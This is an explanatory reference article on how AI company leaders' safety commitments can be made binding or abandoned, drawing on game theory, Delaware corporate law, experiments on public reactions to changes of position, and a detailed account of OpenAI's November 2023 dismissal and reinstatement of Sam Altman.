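# Holding AI company leaders to their safety commitments: how changes of position are judged, and what boards, trusts and public benefit structures do

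## What a safety commitment is and what can hold a chief executive to it

A safety commitment is a public statement by a company or its leader about what the company will or will not do to limit the risks of its AI systems. A company might promise to test each new model for dangerous abilities before release, to let outsiders examine it, or to hold it back until certain safeguards work. Frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose models, have made many such statements since 2023. The five best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, and all have since changed their position on some point of safety.

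Outsiders care about these promises because much of the possible harm would fall on people who neither own nor run the companies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) treats this as a market failure because a developer does not bear the full social cost of its product and so has too little reason to spend money on preventing harm. Several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but according to the report there is little evidence on how well these work over the long term.

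### From a remark to a statute

The form of a safety commitment matters at least as much as its wording, because the form determines who can change the commitment and who can act on a breach. The table lists the forms roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Form | Who can change it | Who can complain |
|---|---|---|
| Interview remark or essay | The speaker, at any time | Anyone, but only in public |
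| Company policy | Management, sometimes with the board's approval | Staff, customers and critics, usually without a legal claim |
| Pledge to a government | The company | The government, usually without a legal claim |
| Corporate charter | The board and a majority of the shares, together | Stockholders, in court |
| Contract or settlement | The parties, by agreement | The other party, in court |
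| Statute | The legislature | Whoever has power to enforce it, often a regulator or attorney general |

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a game-theory paper, opens with that call. Amodei could withdraw the call tomorrow and nobody would have a claim against him. A company policy is somewhat harder to abandon. Most frontier developers publish a frontier safety framework, which sets out the dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do when a model has them. Staff build procedures around the framework, and critics can compare any new version with the old one. But the company can still change the framework, because it wrote the document itself.

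The best-known pledge to a government is the set of eight voluntary commitments that 15 companies made to the White House in 2023. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) reports that the companies said they intended to follow them until regulation covering the same issues came into force. The July 2023 text covered only generative models more powerful than the industry frontier at the time, so a company slightly behind the leader could arguably release a new model that the commitments didn't cover.

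A corporate charter is the founding document that a company files with the state. It is not a "forever" contract, according to the law textbook Open Casebook. The board has to propose any amendment, and a majority of the outstanding shares has to approve it. Founders can require a larger majority. Under the Delaware Code's *Amendment of Certificate of Incorporation; Changes in Capital and Capital Stock*, if the charter requires a two-thirds vote for some decision, removing that requirement also takes a two-thirds vote.

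A company can change a contract or legal settlement only if an outside party agrees, and that party can sue if the company breaks it. Statutes on safety frameworks now exist, and companies cannot amend them. A government order is easier to undo than a statute. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives the example of a 2023 US order that required developers of powerful models to share safety details with the government and did not survive the change of administration.

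The ranking is rough, and a statement can move up it when the company repeats it in a more binding document. For example, a company can be legally liable if it repeats a materially false safety claim in its S-1, the filing it makes with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public.

### When a promise is believable

Suppose a chief executive promises to delay the next model by three months if tests show, say, that it could help an amateur make a pathogen. The company is small, and the delay would cost it $50 million in lost sales. Breaking the promise would cost $100 million, because some customers and researchers would leave (these figures are invented). Keeping the promise costs less, so outsiders can believe it.

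Two years later the company is much bigger, a rival is close behind, and the danger sign appears. Delaying the release would now cost $400 million, while breaking the promise would still cost $100 million. An executive who looks only at the money releases the model and saves $300 million, even if the promise was sincere when it was made.

Write *D* for the cost of the delay, *B* for the cost of a breach that comes to light, and *p* for the chance that it does. Money favours keeping the promise only if

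*p* × *B* > *D*.

The company could raise *B* by signing a contract to forfeit $350 million if it releases early. If outsiders were certain to find out, a breach would then cost $450 million, which is more than the delay would. If the chance of discovery is one in two, the expected cost falls to $225 million, which is less than the cost of the delay. A penalty is therefore a weak deterrent unless outsiders have some way to see what the company is doing.

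A chief executive may also care about the pathogen, and for some people that reason to wait would outweigh $300 million. But outsiders cannot observe whether an executive cares, and one who does not has good reason to sound like one who does.

A chief executive's bare promise to delay a dangerous model is cheap talk, a statement the speaker can make or break without penalty. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) argues that such statements can still be informative. A job applicant who would be miserable in a job beyond her abilities has no reason to lie about them, so an employer can simply ask. Talk loses its value when the speaker wants the listener to believe the same thing whatever the truth is. The paper proposes two tests for statements about future conduct. A promise is *self-signalling* if the speaker wants listeners to believe it only when it is true. It is *self-committing* if,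 once listeners believe it, the speaker has an incentive to carry it out. The promise to delay a model fails both tests, because the company enjoys the goodwill whether or not it means to wait, and the goodwill gives it no added incentive to wait when the time comes.

Promises of the form "we will slow down if our rivals do" are harder to judge, because their credibility depends on what game the companies are playing. In one of Farrell and Rabin's examples, a prisoner's dilemma, two partners each get 7 if both work hard and 6 if both slack, while a lone slacker gets 8 and leaves the other with 5. Each does better by slacking whatever the other does, so talk doesn't help. In their stag hunt, two hunters get 9 each if they cooperate and 7 each if both hunt rabbits, while a hunter who defects alone gets 8 and leaves the other with nothing. Each wants to cooperate if sure the other will. The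 game theorist Robert Aumann objected that even a hunter who intends to hunt rabbits would like the other to hunt the stag, so a promise to cooperate is no evidence that he will. Farrell and Rabin acknowledged the force of this objection but still suspected that talk would help a good deal.

Nobody has settled which of these games the AI race resembles. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* models two profit-maximising firms and a safety threshold that rises with research. In its pacing strategy, the firm ahead runs to a chosen distance beyond the threshold, then pauses until either safety or its rival catches up, while the firm behind always races. If the firms start level, then under some conditions, including one on how they discount the future, the only equilibrium is for both to race endlessly. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports similar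 behaviour by those behind in a laboratory game. Participants who were losing were more inclined to choose the unsafe option, and players also responded to what their opponent had just done. Participants in a stylised game are not chief executives, but their behaviour shifted in the same direction as the invented example did when the rival drew close.

A costly signal is the natural answer to cheap talk. It is an act that would be too expensive for someone who did not mean what they say. The $350 million forfeit works this way: an executive who plans to wait loses little by signing, whereas one who plans to release early would be signing away the money. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, distinguishes four mechanisms:

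- **Tying hands:** making a commitment before an audience that will punish a retreat.
- **Sunk costs:** paying at the outset, for instance for testing facilities.
- **Installment costs:** accepting a continuing expense, such as repeated verification.
- **Reducible costs:** paying up front for something that later conduct can partly earn back, such as more interpretable models.

On this account, a public promise can also be a costly signal if somebody will penalize the speaker for abandoning it. If staff would resign when a chief executive reverses a position set out in an essay, that essay may constrain the executive more than a formal policy that nobody reads.

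Economists use the term "time inconsistency" for the shift between the first year and the third. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, used the example of a flood plain. A government doesn't want anyone to build there, so it announces that it will not pay for levees. People expect it to pay once the houses are standing, so they build, and it pays. This can happen even if the government is honest and far-sighted. An AI company's promise to pause has a similar weakness. If investors expect the company to release anyway, they will fund data centres on that assumption, and a pause will then be too expensive because it would leave those data centres idle.

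Rigid rules are one remedy, but they leave no room to respond to surprises. The Nobel Prize's *Business Cycles and Time-consistent Economic Policy* (2004) describes how later research on monetary policy turned instead to changing the institutions, and how countries such as New Zealand and Britain delegated decisions to independent central bankers with a stated goal. Companies can similarly give power over the board to people who do not profit from the release, as Anthropic's trust and OpenAI's nonprofit are supposed to do. *The AI Risk Spectrum* goes further and argues that a company cannot credibly promise to maintain safety standards without outside enforcement. That seems too strong when keeping the promise costs little, but it is probably about right when the cost is $400 million a quarter.

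### What an ordinary board can do

Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, whose law puts the board above the chief executive. Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* provisions, the board manages the company's business or directs those who do. The bylaws or the board set officers' terms, and the board can usually dismiss a chief executive at any time. It can also take milder steps, such as requiring its own approval before a release or giving safety decisions to a committee of directors.

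The board's check on the chief executive has two weak points. First, directors depend on management for information, and the law protects a director who relies in good faith on reports from the company's officers. The board may well learn about the danger sign from the person it is supposed to check. Second, holders of a majority of the voting shares can normally remove directors, with or without cause, so a chief executive with enough votes, or enough support from large shareholders, can replace the directors who would vote for dismissal. If the charter reserves some board seats for a particular class of stock, however, only that class can remove those directors without cause.

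Directors also have a fiduciary duty, the legal duty to act loyally and carefully for the company and those it serves. In an ordinary Delaware corporation, the ultimate purpose is stockholder value. A board may still delay a model, but it must be able to defend the delay as good for the business in the long run.

### The public benefit corporation

Since 2013, Delaware has offered an alternative, the public benefit corporation (PBC). This is a for-profit company whose directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in the charter. Anthropic is a PBC, and so is OpenAI's for-profit company. The directors' duty is in section 365 of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter. That section is still current, as the amendments that took effect on August 1, 2026 changed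 only three other sections, according to Richards, Layton & Finger's *2026 Amendments to the Delaware General Corporation Law* (2026).

The means of enforcing the duty are limited. At least every two years, the company must give its stockholders a statement of its objectives, the standards it uses to measure progress, the facts about that progress, and its own assessment of its success. It does not have to publish the statement unless its charter or bylaws require it.

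Only stockholders can sue over the balance, and those suing must own, alone or together, at least 2% of the outstanding shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. For an unlisted company worth $500 billion, 2% is a stake of $10 billion. Going public would lower the minimum to $2 million. Ordinary corporations have no such minimum for suits that stockholders bring on the company's behalf, according to Open Casebook.

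The people the company is meant to benefit have no right to sue. Under Section 365, directors owe no duty to anyone because of that person's interest in the public benefit. Delaware presumably ruled this out because a duty to everyone affected by AI would let almost anybody challenge almost any decision.

Even when a stockholder can sue, directors have a generous safe harbour. A director has met the duty if the decision was informed and disinterested and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". The first court decision on these duties came on July 29, 2026. Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues, in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, describe a private PBC whose directors approved a financing that would raise two investors' share of the stock from about 25% to nearly 85%. Other stockholders sued the committee that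 had negotiated it. The judge held that PBC directors cannot seek only the best value for stockholders, even in a sale of control, and dismissed the case under the safe harbour.

That case was about money, but its reasoning probably extends to safety. A PBC board has strong protection against angry shareholders whether it holds back a lucrative model or releases it after seeing the same test results. PBC status therefore allows directors to keep a safety promise but does very little to compel them. A company can also give up that status, and a 2020 amendment cut the vote needed to do so from two-thirds of the outstanding shares to a simple majority (Sullivan & Cromwell, 2020).

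### Four questions for a change of position

The following sections examine each case using the same four questions. These questions were written for this reference, and no court or regulator uses them as a test.

1. What exactly did the company or its leader promise?
2. When and how did the promise change?
3. Does the stated reason hold up?
4. Who could have refused the change, and at what cost?

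Critics and defenders of a chief executive often argue about different things because they don't distinguish between three kinds of event. In the pathogen example, if the danger sign appears and the company quietly releases the model on schedule, it has broken its promise. If it announces in advance that it is withdrawing the delay rule, and explains why, it has revised the promise openly. If its scientists conclude from better experiments that the sign does not indicate danger, they have changed their minds about the facts, but that alone doesn't change the promise. The company could still wait the three months, as it promised.

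Real cases mix these kinds of change. A chief executive who wants out of a promise will tend to find new facts that justify leaving it, and an open revision published the week after the danger sign appears is hard to tell from a breach. A revision made while the promise is still easy to keep deserves more trust than one made when keeping it has become hard.

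## How people judge leaders who change their position: experiments and polls

Psychologists and political scientists have run experiments that measure part of the penalty a leader faces for going back on a public statement. Participants read about a leader who takes a position and later abandons it, then rate the leader. Researchers randomly assign participants different versions of the story to isolate the effect of the change itself or of the reason the leader gave. Most of the leaders are invented politicians, and a few are invented managers and CEOs.

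### Abandoning a moral stance

*Hypocritical Flip-Flop, or Courageous Evolution?* (Kreps, Laurin and Merritt, 2017) provides the closest evidence on how people would react if a chief executive called AI safety a moral duty and later changed course. The researchers ran 15 online experiments with more than 5,500 American participants, according to Medical Xpress' *Mind changing can be risky* (2017). Some participants read about a leader who had taken a position on moral grounds, and others about one who had taken it on practical grounds. Both leaders then changed their minds.

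*Political and business leaders who change their moral stance* (Fradera, 2018) describes a typical experiment. Nearly 800 people read about a member of Congress with a view on the death penalty or same-sex marriage. In the moral version, the politician called the issue a matter of justice, and in the pragmatic version, the politician talked about the cost of changing government systems. Participants rated the politician, learned that he or she had switched sides, read the new explanation and rated the politician again.

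Participants rated the politicians who had started from a moral stance worse, even when they agreed with the new position. Fritz, in *Understanding the Dangers of Mind Changes in Political Leadership*, tallies the results of all 15 experiments. Participants rated such leaders as significantly more hypocritical in 11 experiments and as less effective in 5. Three of the five results on support for the leader showed a significant loss. Nearly all the remaining results leaned the same way, and the pattern also held for business leaders. The effect was modest, though, and the evidence that people see hypocrisy is much stronger than the evidence that they withdraw their support.

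Both leaders in each comparison had changed their minds, so the experiments measure only how much moral language adds to the penalty for doing so.

In the experiments in *Leaders’ Use of Moral Justifications Increases Policy Support*, people supported a policy more when the leader defended it with moral values than with costs and benefits, because they thought such a leader had better character. A chief executive who presents safety as a duty therefore gains goodwill at first but risks more blame if they later change position. That risk makes the statement slightly more credible than a remark that safety is good for business.

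Kreps and her co-authors looked for ways to remove the penalty and mostly failed. The penalty was similar whether or not the leader appealed to the same moral value before and after the change, and whether or not the leader depended on popular support and so had a reason to pander. Moral relativists reacted like everyone else. Two explanations partly helped. When leaders attributed the change to a personally transformative experience or to outside forces beyond their control, participants still saw them as more hypocritical, but no longer as less effective or less worthy of support. Leaders who dropped a moral position for pragmatic reasons fared worse.

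On these findings, how people judge a chief executive who cites competition should depend on the wording. "We would lose customers" is a pragmatic reason, the kind that made matters worse, while "Our rivals will build it anyway, and we can't stop them" cites an outside force, the kind that protected support. Both sentences can describe the same situation, and an executive with good advisers will choose the second. Anyone judging a reversal such as Anthropic's, which dropped its pause commitment in February 2026, should expect the second wording to work on audiences whether or not the pressure was irresistible.

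### What a switch costs

To measure the whole penalty for changing position, researchers have to compare a leader who changed with one who didn't. The political scientists Michael Tomz and Robert Van Houweling asked respondents to choose between two candidates after reading each one's past and present positions on abortion and on taxing the wealthy. The Stanford Review's *A Guide to Flip-Flopping* reports early results from a talk by Van Houweling. In those results, a consistent candidate took 57% of the vote, on average, against an inconsistent one.

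Part of the problem was that people doubted the new position. When a candidate had always favoured raising taxes on the rich, 84% of respondents believed he would try to do it, compared with 54% when he had previously wanted to cut them. Another 36% expected the candidate who had switched to leave those taxes unchanged. People may similarly doubt an AI executive who becomes *more* cautious.

Opinion polls can mislead here because they measure how popular a position is, not how much credit a leader will get for adopting it. In Van Houweling's data, 63% of Americans wanted higher taxes on the wealthy and only 7% wanted lower ones. If voters chose the candidate closest to their own view, a candidate who switched from cutting these taxes to raising them would have gained 43 points over an opponent who did not switch. The actual gain was 15 points. If polls show large majorities in favour of slowing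 AI down, a chief executive who switches to that view should expect much less credit than the polls suggest. Polls on trust in a named executive need similar care, because a low score for Sam Altman, Dario Amodei, Elon Musk or Mark Zuckerberg could reflect a broken promise or a dislike of AI that predates the promise.

Van Houweling found that voters punished switches on taxes more than switches on abortion, which surprised him and is hard to square with the work on moral stances. By contrast, Fritz cites an earlier study by Margit Tavits, covering 23 democracies over 40 years, in which voters tolerated shifts on pragmatic issues but punished shifts on matters of principle. These findings don't directly contradict Kreps and her co-authors, who varied the argument a leader used, whereas Van Houweling and Tavits compared issues. But it would be rash to assume that people will judge a leader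 more harshly for a reversal on safety just because safety is a moral subject.

Voters seem to hold politicians more strictly to a formal pledge than to an ordinary position. Tomz and Van Houweling also tested the "No New Taxes" pledge that many Republican politicians had signed. The American Prospect (2012) quotes their conclusion that signatories would almost never gain votes by breaking it, even in a debt crisis. Even voters who disagreed with the pledge punished politicians who broke it. This is the "tying hands" mechanism described earlier.

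The journalist Ezra Klein objected that voters in the experiment knew nothing about the candidates except the pledge, whereas a well-liked senator might survive breaking it. *The American Prospect* said he was probably right, since the researchers had called their politicians "Senator A" and "Senator B". A later experiment, *Is There a Trump Effect?*, used real names. Both Donald Trump and Barack Obama lost support when they backed down from a threat, though less when they justified the decision. So being well known does not remove the penalty, which matters for executives such as Musk.

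A bigger difficulty in applying these experiments to AI companies is that the public doesn't elect their chief executives. A senator who loses 14 points with the public may lose the seat, but the same drop would affect a chief executive only if customers, employees, investors or legislators acted on their disapproval. None of the experiments measured whether they would.

### When the leader cites new information

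In a 2012 experiment, Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz described a US president who threatens to use force abroad and then backs down. The president lost much less approval if he cited new information. In *Backing Out or Backing In?* (2015), Levy, McKoy and colleagues repeated the test and added the reverse case, a president who promises to stay out of a conflict and then joins it. They recruited 2,226 American respondents online in summer 2014. The table gives the share who approved of the president's handling of the crisis.

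| How the crisis ended | President kept to the first statement | President reversed it without a reason | President reversed it after new information |
|---|---|---|---|
| The US stayed out | 51% | 29% | 65% |
| The US used force | 53% | 41% | 51% |

A president who backed down from a threat without giving a reason lost 22 points, and one who broke a promise to stay out lost 12. Both losses disappeared when the president cited new information, and the one who had backed down from a threat ended up 14 points ahead of a president who had promised to stay out and done so. That 14-point gain is less certain than the recovery from the losses, because the corresponding gain in the 2012 experiment was only 6 points, from 33% to 39%, and was not statistically significant.

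A pause commitment is closer to the promise to stay out, since the company promises not to do something. By that comparison, a chief executive who cites new evidence for breaking it can hope to avoid blame but not to earn praise.

Levy and colleagues offer a possible reason why respondents judged the broken promise less harshly than the broken threat. The president had said exactly what would trigger military action but had attached no conditions to staying out, so respondents may have assumed the promise to stay out was only temporary. If that is right, AI companies have an unfortunate incentive to keep their safety commitments vague. When a frontier safety framework names a test result and the required response, it is easy to tell if the company breaks it, while a company that drops a vague assurance of caution would face less disapproval.

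The experiment made the new information unusually convincing by telling respondents that military experts agreed with the president's new course. A follow-up survey tested the intelligence and the experts' agreement separately and found that each helped by itself, the intelligence slightly more. Respondents had no reason to question whether the information was genuine, whereas when an AI company says that new evidence has changed its mind, the evidence often comes from its own laboratory.

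In *The Role of Elite Accounts in Mitigating the Negative Effects of Repositioning*, Robison (2016) compared several kinds of reason a politician might give for changing position. One experiment, with 1,550 American adults, concerned a candidate's position on an immigration bill. The other, with 1,078, concerned a member of Congress and a patent bill. An unexplained switch lowered the politician's rating by 0.30 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.40 in the second. The larger drop would move a politician from an average rating to one higher than only about a third of ratings.

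The reasons varied a great deal in how well they worked:

- **New information** recovered almost all of the loss, leaving the politician 0.04 standard deviations below the baseline.
- **Personal conscience** recovered more than half of it, leaving a gap of 0.15.
- **Fairness to society** cut the loss from 0.30 to 0.15.
- **Weighing the good and bad effects of the bill** did almost nothing, leaving a gap of 0.26.

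The last of these, weighing effects, most resembles an honest account of dropping a safety commitment under competitive pressure. An example is a chief executive who says "we compared the risk of releasing with the risk of falling behind, and the second was worse". If Robison's results carry over, people will judge that executive less favourably than one who says "we have learned something new", even if the first statement is the true one.

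Contrary to Robison's expectation, good reasons did not work by convincing people that the politician had good motives. In the immigration experiment, participants who read a justification attached more importance to political motives, such as winning office, than those who read none. In the patent experiment, those who read about new information still ranked political motives above policy ones. People apparently excuse a politician while still suspecting his motives. A recovery in a chief executive's approval ratings is therefore poor evidence that the public believes the explanation, let alone that it is true.

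False accusations also hurt the member of Congress. Participants who read that he had been accused of switching but cleared by fact-checkers still rated him 0.28 standard deviations below the baseline. Anyone who tracks AI companies' promises therefore has reason to check the original wording before calling something a reversal.

### Companies that contradict themselves

Consumer research on corporate social responsibility studies companies, though not AI developers. It has found that consumers see more hypocrisy when a company states its principles and then violates them than when the bad conduct comes first. A company that publishes an environmental policy after being caught polluting can look as if it is making amends. AI companies are mostly in the worse position, because they publish a safety commitment before the model that will test it exists.

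Lewin and Warren (2024), in *Hypocrites! Social Media Reactions and Stakeholder Backlash to Conflicting CSR Information*, found that backlash to conflicting information about corporate social responsibility was worse for companies with strong credibility. If the same holds for AI companies, the one that has talked most about safety would face the most backlash for a reversal, while a rival that never promised much would face little for doing the same thing.

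Leaders gain little public support by keeping a promise. *Asymmetric Accountability* reports two experiments, with 13,000 and 10,000 participants, on governments' real election pledges. Broken pledges often affected people's judgments of a government more than kept ones did. Keeping a pledge could even reduce a government's overall support, because it annoyed opponents more than it pleased supporters. A chief executive who considered only public approval might reasonably decide not to make any promises.

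### Whether blame discourages honesty

If people punish every change of position, leaders have a reason not to admit changing their minds. Fritz worries that a politician who fears the charge of hypocrisy will defend the old view in public and act on the new one in private, and so become a hypocrite. Similarly, an AI company that discovers a flaw in its safety rule could leave the rule on its website and quietly stop following it to avoid bad press. Outsiders would then be worse off than if the company had openly revised the rule.

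Leaders may face pressure to make absolute commitments even before they change position. *On Being Honest About Dishonesty* (Huppert, Herzog and colleagues, 2023) reports six studies of attitudes to lying, with 3,545 participants. The results suggest that admitting lying is sometimes justified can hurt a person's reputation more than condemning it absolutely and then doing it. An executive who says "we will never release a dangerous model" may therefore be more popular than one who lists the circumstances in which the company might, though the second statement is far more useful to anyone planning around it.

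The worry is a good reason not to blame *every* change, but a much weaker reason not to blame changes whose reason or timing is unconvincing. Fritz points out that participants in most of these experiments lacked the facts people normally use to judge sincerity, such as what the leader stood to gain, how quickly the change came and whether the leader had a habit of changing. When experimenters have supplied some of these facts, they have affected participants' judgments. *When is Changing Policy Positions Costly for Politicians?* (Doherty, Dowling and Miller, 2016) found that the penalty was smaller for changes made longer ago. In *Way She Moves*, an experiment with 6,957 participants in Flanders, people judged frequent repositioning negatively. That is relevant to a leader like OpenAI's Sam Altman, who has changed position on safety more than once.

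Fritz also advises leaders to explain a change in person, so that people can observe their body language. He cites research in which people distinguished lies from truth only 54% of the time, barely better than chance, but argues that followers can also draw on a relationship built up over years. Few outsiders have that kind of relationship with the head of an AI company, so for most of them body language is weak evidence, and documents and dates are more useful.

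Suppose the danger sign in the earlier pathogen example appears, and the chief executive announces that better experiments have shown it to be harmless. Outsiders can ask whether the company has published those experiments, whether it began them before or after the sign appeared, and whether scientists it doesn't pay agree. They can also ask who benefits. They would have much less reason for suspicion if the new evidence had led the company to extend the delay from three months to six and lose more sales.

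A company's claim that it changed position because of competition can also be checked, but competition is usually a weaker reason than new evidence. A company that already had several rivals when it made its promise knew they might not wait. If it later cites competition, it should be able to name something that has changed since the promise, such as a rival's release or a law that failed to pass, and explain why it did not foresee that change.

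Critics might do better to press these points than to repeat the charge of inconsistency. *Candidate Repositioning, Valence, and a Backfire Effect from Criticism* (Gooch, 2022) tested how 2,694 respondents judged candidates who switched position on asylum policy. Switching lowered the candidates' ratings. According to Gooch's summary for LSE, *While the public punishes politicians who flip flop criticism from the media* (2022), media criticism might not have hurt them further, perhaps because it looked like piling on.

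## OpenAI's board dismisses Sam Altman and takes him back, November 2023

On Friday, November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. By the following Tuesday it had agreed to take him back, and three of the four directors who had voted against him were leaving the board. The episode is the strongest test so far of a board's power over the head of a frontier AI company, because these directors had much more freedom to act than most and still lost.

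### A board that owed investors nothing

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it created a "capped-profit" company beneath the nonprofit, whose investors could earn only up to a set limit. The nonprofit's board governed both. The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) excerpts a 2018 term sheet in which OpenAI advised investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation" and told them that the directors' fiduciary duties ran exclusively to the nonprofit. Unlike an ordinary Delaware board, OpenAI's board did not have to justify a costly delay to stockholders. Because a nonprofit has no shareholders, neither Altman nor any investor could vote the directors out.

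The board had six members. Three were OpenAI executives: Altman; the president, Greg Brockman, who chaired the board; and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. The other three were independent directors: Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, who works at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The independent directors held no equity in OpenAI, as OpenAI (2023) said when it announced the dismissal.

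Microsoft, OpenAI's main funder, had put in $13 billion over three deals but had no seat on the board. Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman Day 9* (2026) reports that Microsoft did have an "exclusive" licence to sell products based on OpenAI's technology, a share of the profits, and a right to take part in major decisions that affected commercialisation. The early agreements gave Microsoft no rights over artificial general intelligence (AGI), the better-than-human AI that OpenAI was trying to build.

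### Five days

On Friday the four other directors all voted to remove Altman and told him in a video call. Their public statement said, without giving examples, that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered the board in doing its job. They made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive, and announced that Brockman would stop chairing the board but keep his job. Brockman quit the same day. SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) listed three more departures, including that of Jakub Pachocki, the director of research.

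Over the weekend Murati campaigned to bring Altman and Brockman back. On Sunday Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch, replaced her. Shear lasted until Tuesday, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*.

Fortune (2023) reported that by Monday Microsoft had hired Altman to run an in-house AI lab and offered jobs to the rest of OpenAI's staff. Hundreds of employees signed an open letter asking the board to rehire Altman and Brockman, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (2024), and hundreds said they would leave for Microsoft. Particle News' *Nadella backs OpenAI’s profit pivot*, a digest of later trial coverage, puts the share who threatened to quit at 95%. Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, signed a letter supporting Altman's return.

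On Tuesday, November 21, the board agreed to reinstate Altman. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board, and D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a technology executive, joined as chair, and Larry Summers, an economist, joined as a member. The following week, OpenAI published the terms, which gave Microsoft a non-voting observer on the board, and Altman told staff that the company had not lost a single employee.

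### Why the legal power was not enough

Nobody has shown that the directors lacked the authority to dismiss Altman. They had to reverse the decision because other people could make the consequences of standing by it too severe.

OpenAI's staff threatened to resign. Such threats are usually hard to believe, because an engineer who leaves alone gives up a salary, a team and perhaps some equity. Microsoft's offer of jobs removed most of those losses. Employees could move together and continue much the same work, so the directors had to take the threat seriously. The directors never learned how many people would have left. Sutskever testified that he changed his position because he feared the instability would destroy OpenAI.

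Employees also had money at stake. Many held equity, and a pending share sale was going to let them sell some of it. Investors were unlikely to pay the same price for shares in a company that had just lost its chief executive and was about to lose its researchers. That gave staff a reason to want Altman back whatever they thought of his candour, though it doesn't prove that money motivated them. Sutskever held about $4 billion in vested shares at the time, according to *20+ revelations from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (Heath, 2026). He voted for the dismissal anyway, and later said under oath that he had not been worried about losing the shares.

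Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that he made the offer to stop Altman and Brockman from founding a new company or joining Google or Elon Musk's xAI. "We wanted to hang on to the band," he said, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. A board seat would have added little to Microsoft's leverage over OpenAI. Microsoft already had rights to the existing technology, so with the staff as well it could have carried on without OpenAI, while OpenAI would have struggled without its staff or Microsoft's computing power.

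Finally, the directors gave almost no reasons, even in private. Nadella said he had no warning, could not get clear answers from board members about specifics, and was left wondering about "jealousies". McCauley testified that the directors received reports that Altman and Brockman were meanwhile phoning staff to say there had been "an evil coup", according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). The experiments on politicians described earlier found that people judge an unexplained reversal much more harshly than an explained one, and a board that dismisses a popular chief executive in a two-paragraph statement probably faces a similar reaction.

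### What the outside review found, and what OpenAI published of it

As part of the settlement, the new board promised an independent review. A committee of Taylor and Summers hired the law firm WilmerHale in December 2023. The firm read more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. In March 2024 the board announced its "full confidence" in Altman and Brockman, and Altman rejoined the board. OpenAI published a summary of the findings but not the report itself, as OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024) noted.

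According to the summary OpenAI posted with the announcement, WilmerHale found that the dismissal followed a breakdown of trust and that the directors had acted within their "broad discretion". It also found that they had acted in a hurry, without conducting a full inquiry, warning key stakeholders or letting Altman answer the directors' concerns. They had expected the dismissal to ease management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilise the company. The firm concluded that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

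Two of these findings are weaker than they look. WilmerHale concluded that the November 17 statement accurately recounted the board's reasons, which confirms that the directors believed Altman had not been candid with them but leaves open whether they were right. The finding that his conduct "did not mandate removal" matters little, because a board can dismiss a chief executive it no longer trusts without being forced to. The summary contains no finding on whether Altman had misled his directors, which was the question outsiders cared about.

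The committee was also in an awkward position, because Taylor and Summers had joined the board under the deal that brought Altman back, and a finding against him would have undone that deal. This is a reason to want the full report, though not evidence of bias. Sutskever said under oath that he had no reason to doubt either man's independence. Shivon Zilis, a director until earlier in 2023, was more critical. Her greatest concern, Field (2026) reported from the courtroom, was that the firm had not told the public what really happened. Her view should also be discounted somewhat, because she has four children with Musk, who was suing OpenAI.

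### What the witnesses said under oath

Toner gave some of her account on a podcast in 2024. Much more came out through Musk's lawsuit, in depositions in 2025 and at a trial in spring 2026.

Toner testified that Altman had not given the board "candid and complete information about the safety risks" of OpenAI's products, according to Local News Matters (2026). Robertson and Lopatto's *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* (2026) reports that she learned about ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter. McCauley described lies, resistance to oversight and complaints from senior executives, and said the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". Murati said Altman would tell one person one thing and another the opposite, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).

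Altman rejected all this. He told the jury, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson" (Ortutay and O'Brien, *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*, 2026). When Musk's lawyer suggested that people Altman had done business with had called him a liar, he replied, "I have heard people say that" (Bloomberg, *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*, 2026). An advisory jury sided with OpenAI, and the judge dismissed Musk's claims. Those claims concerned OpenAI's charitable mission, so the verdict does not settle what Altman told his directors.

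The most specific allegation is that OpenAI skipped a safety review it had committed to. OpenAI and Microsoft had set up a Deployment Safety Board to review potentially risky models before release. According to Toner, OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo in November 2023 without that review, and Altman told the directors that the model didn't need one. *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words* (Peters, 2026) reports Murati's testimony that Altman falsely told her OpenAI's legal department had cleared a new model to skip the review. If both accounts are right, Altman quietly made an exception to a safety procedure and gave a false reason for it. That would be a breach, since nobody had openly revised the procedure.

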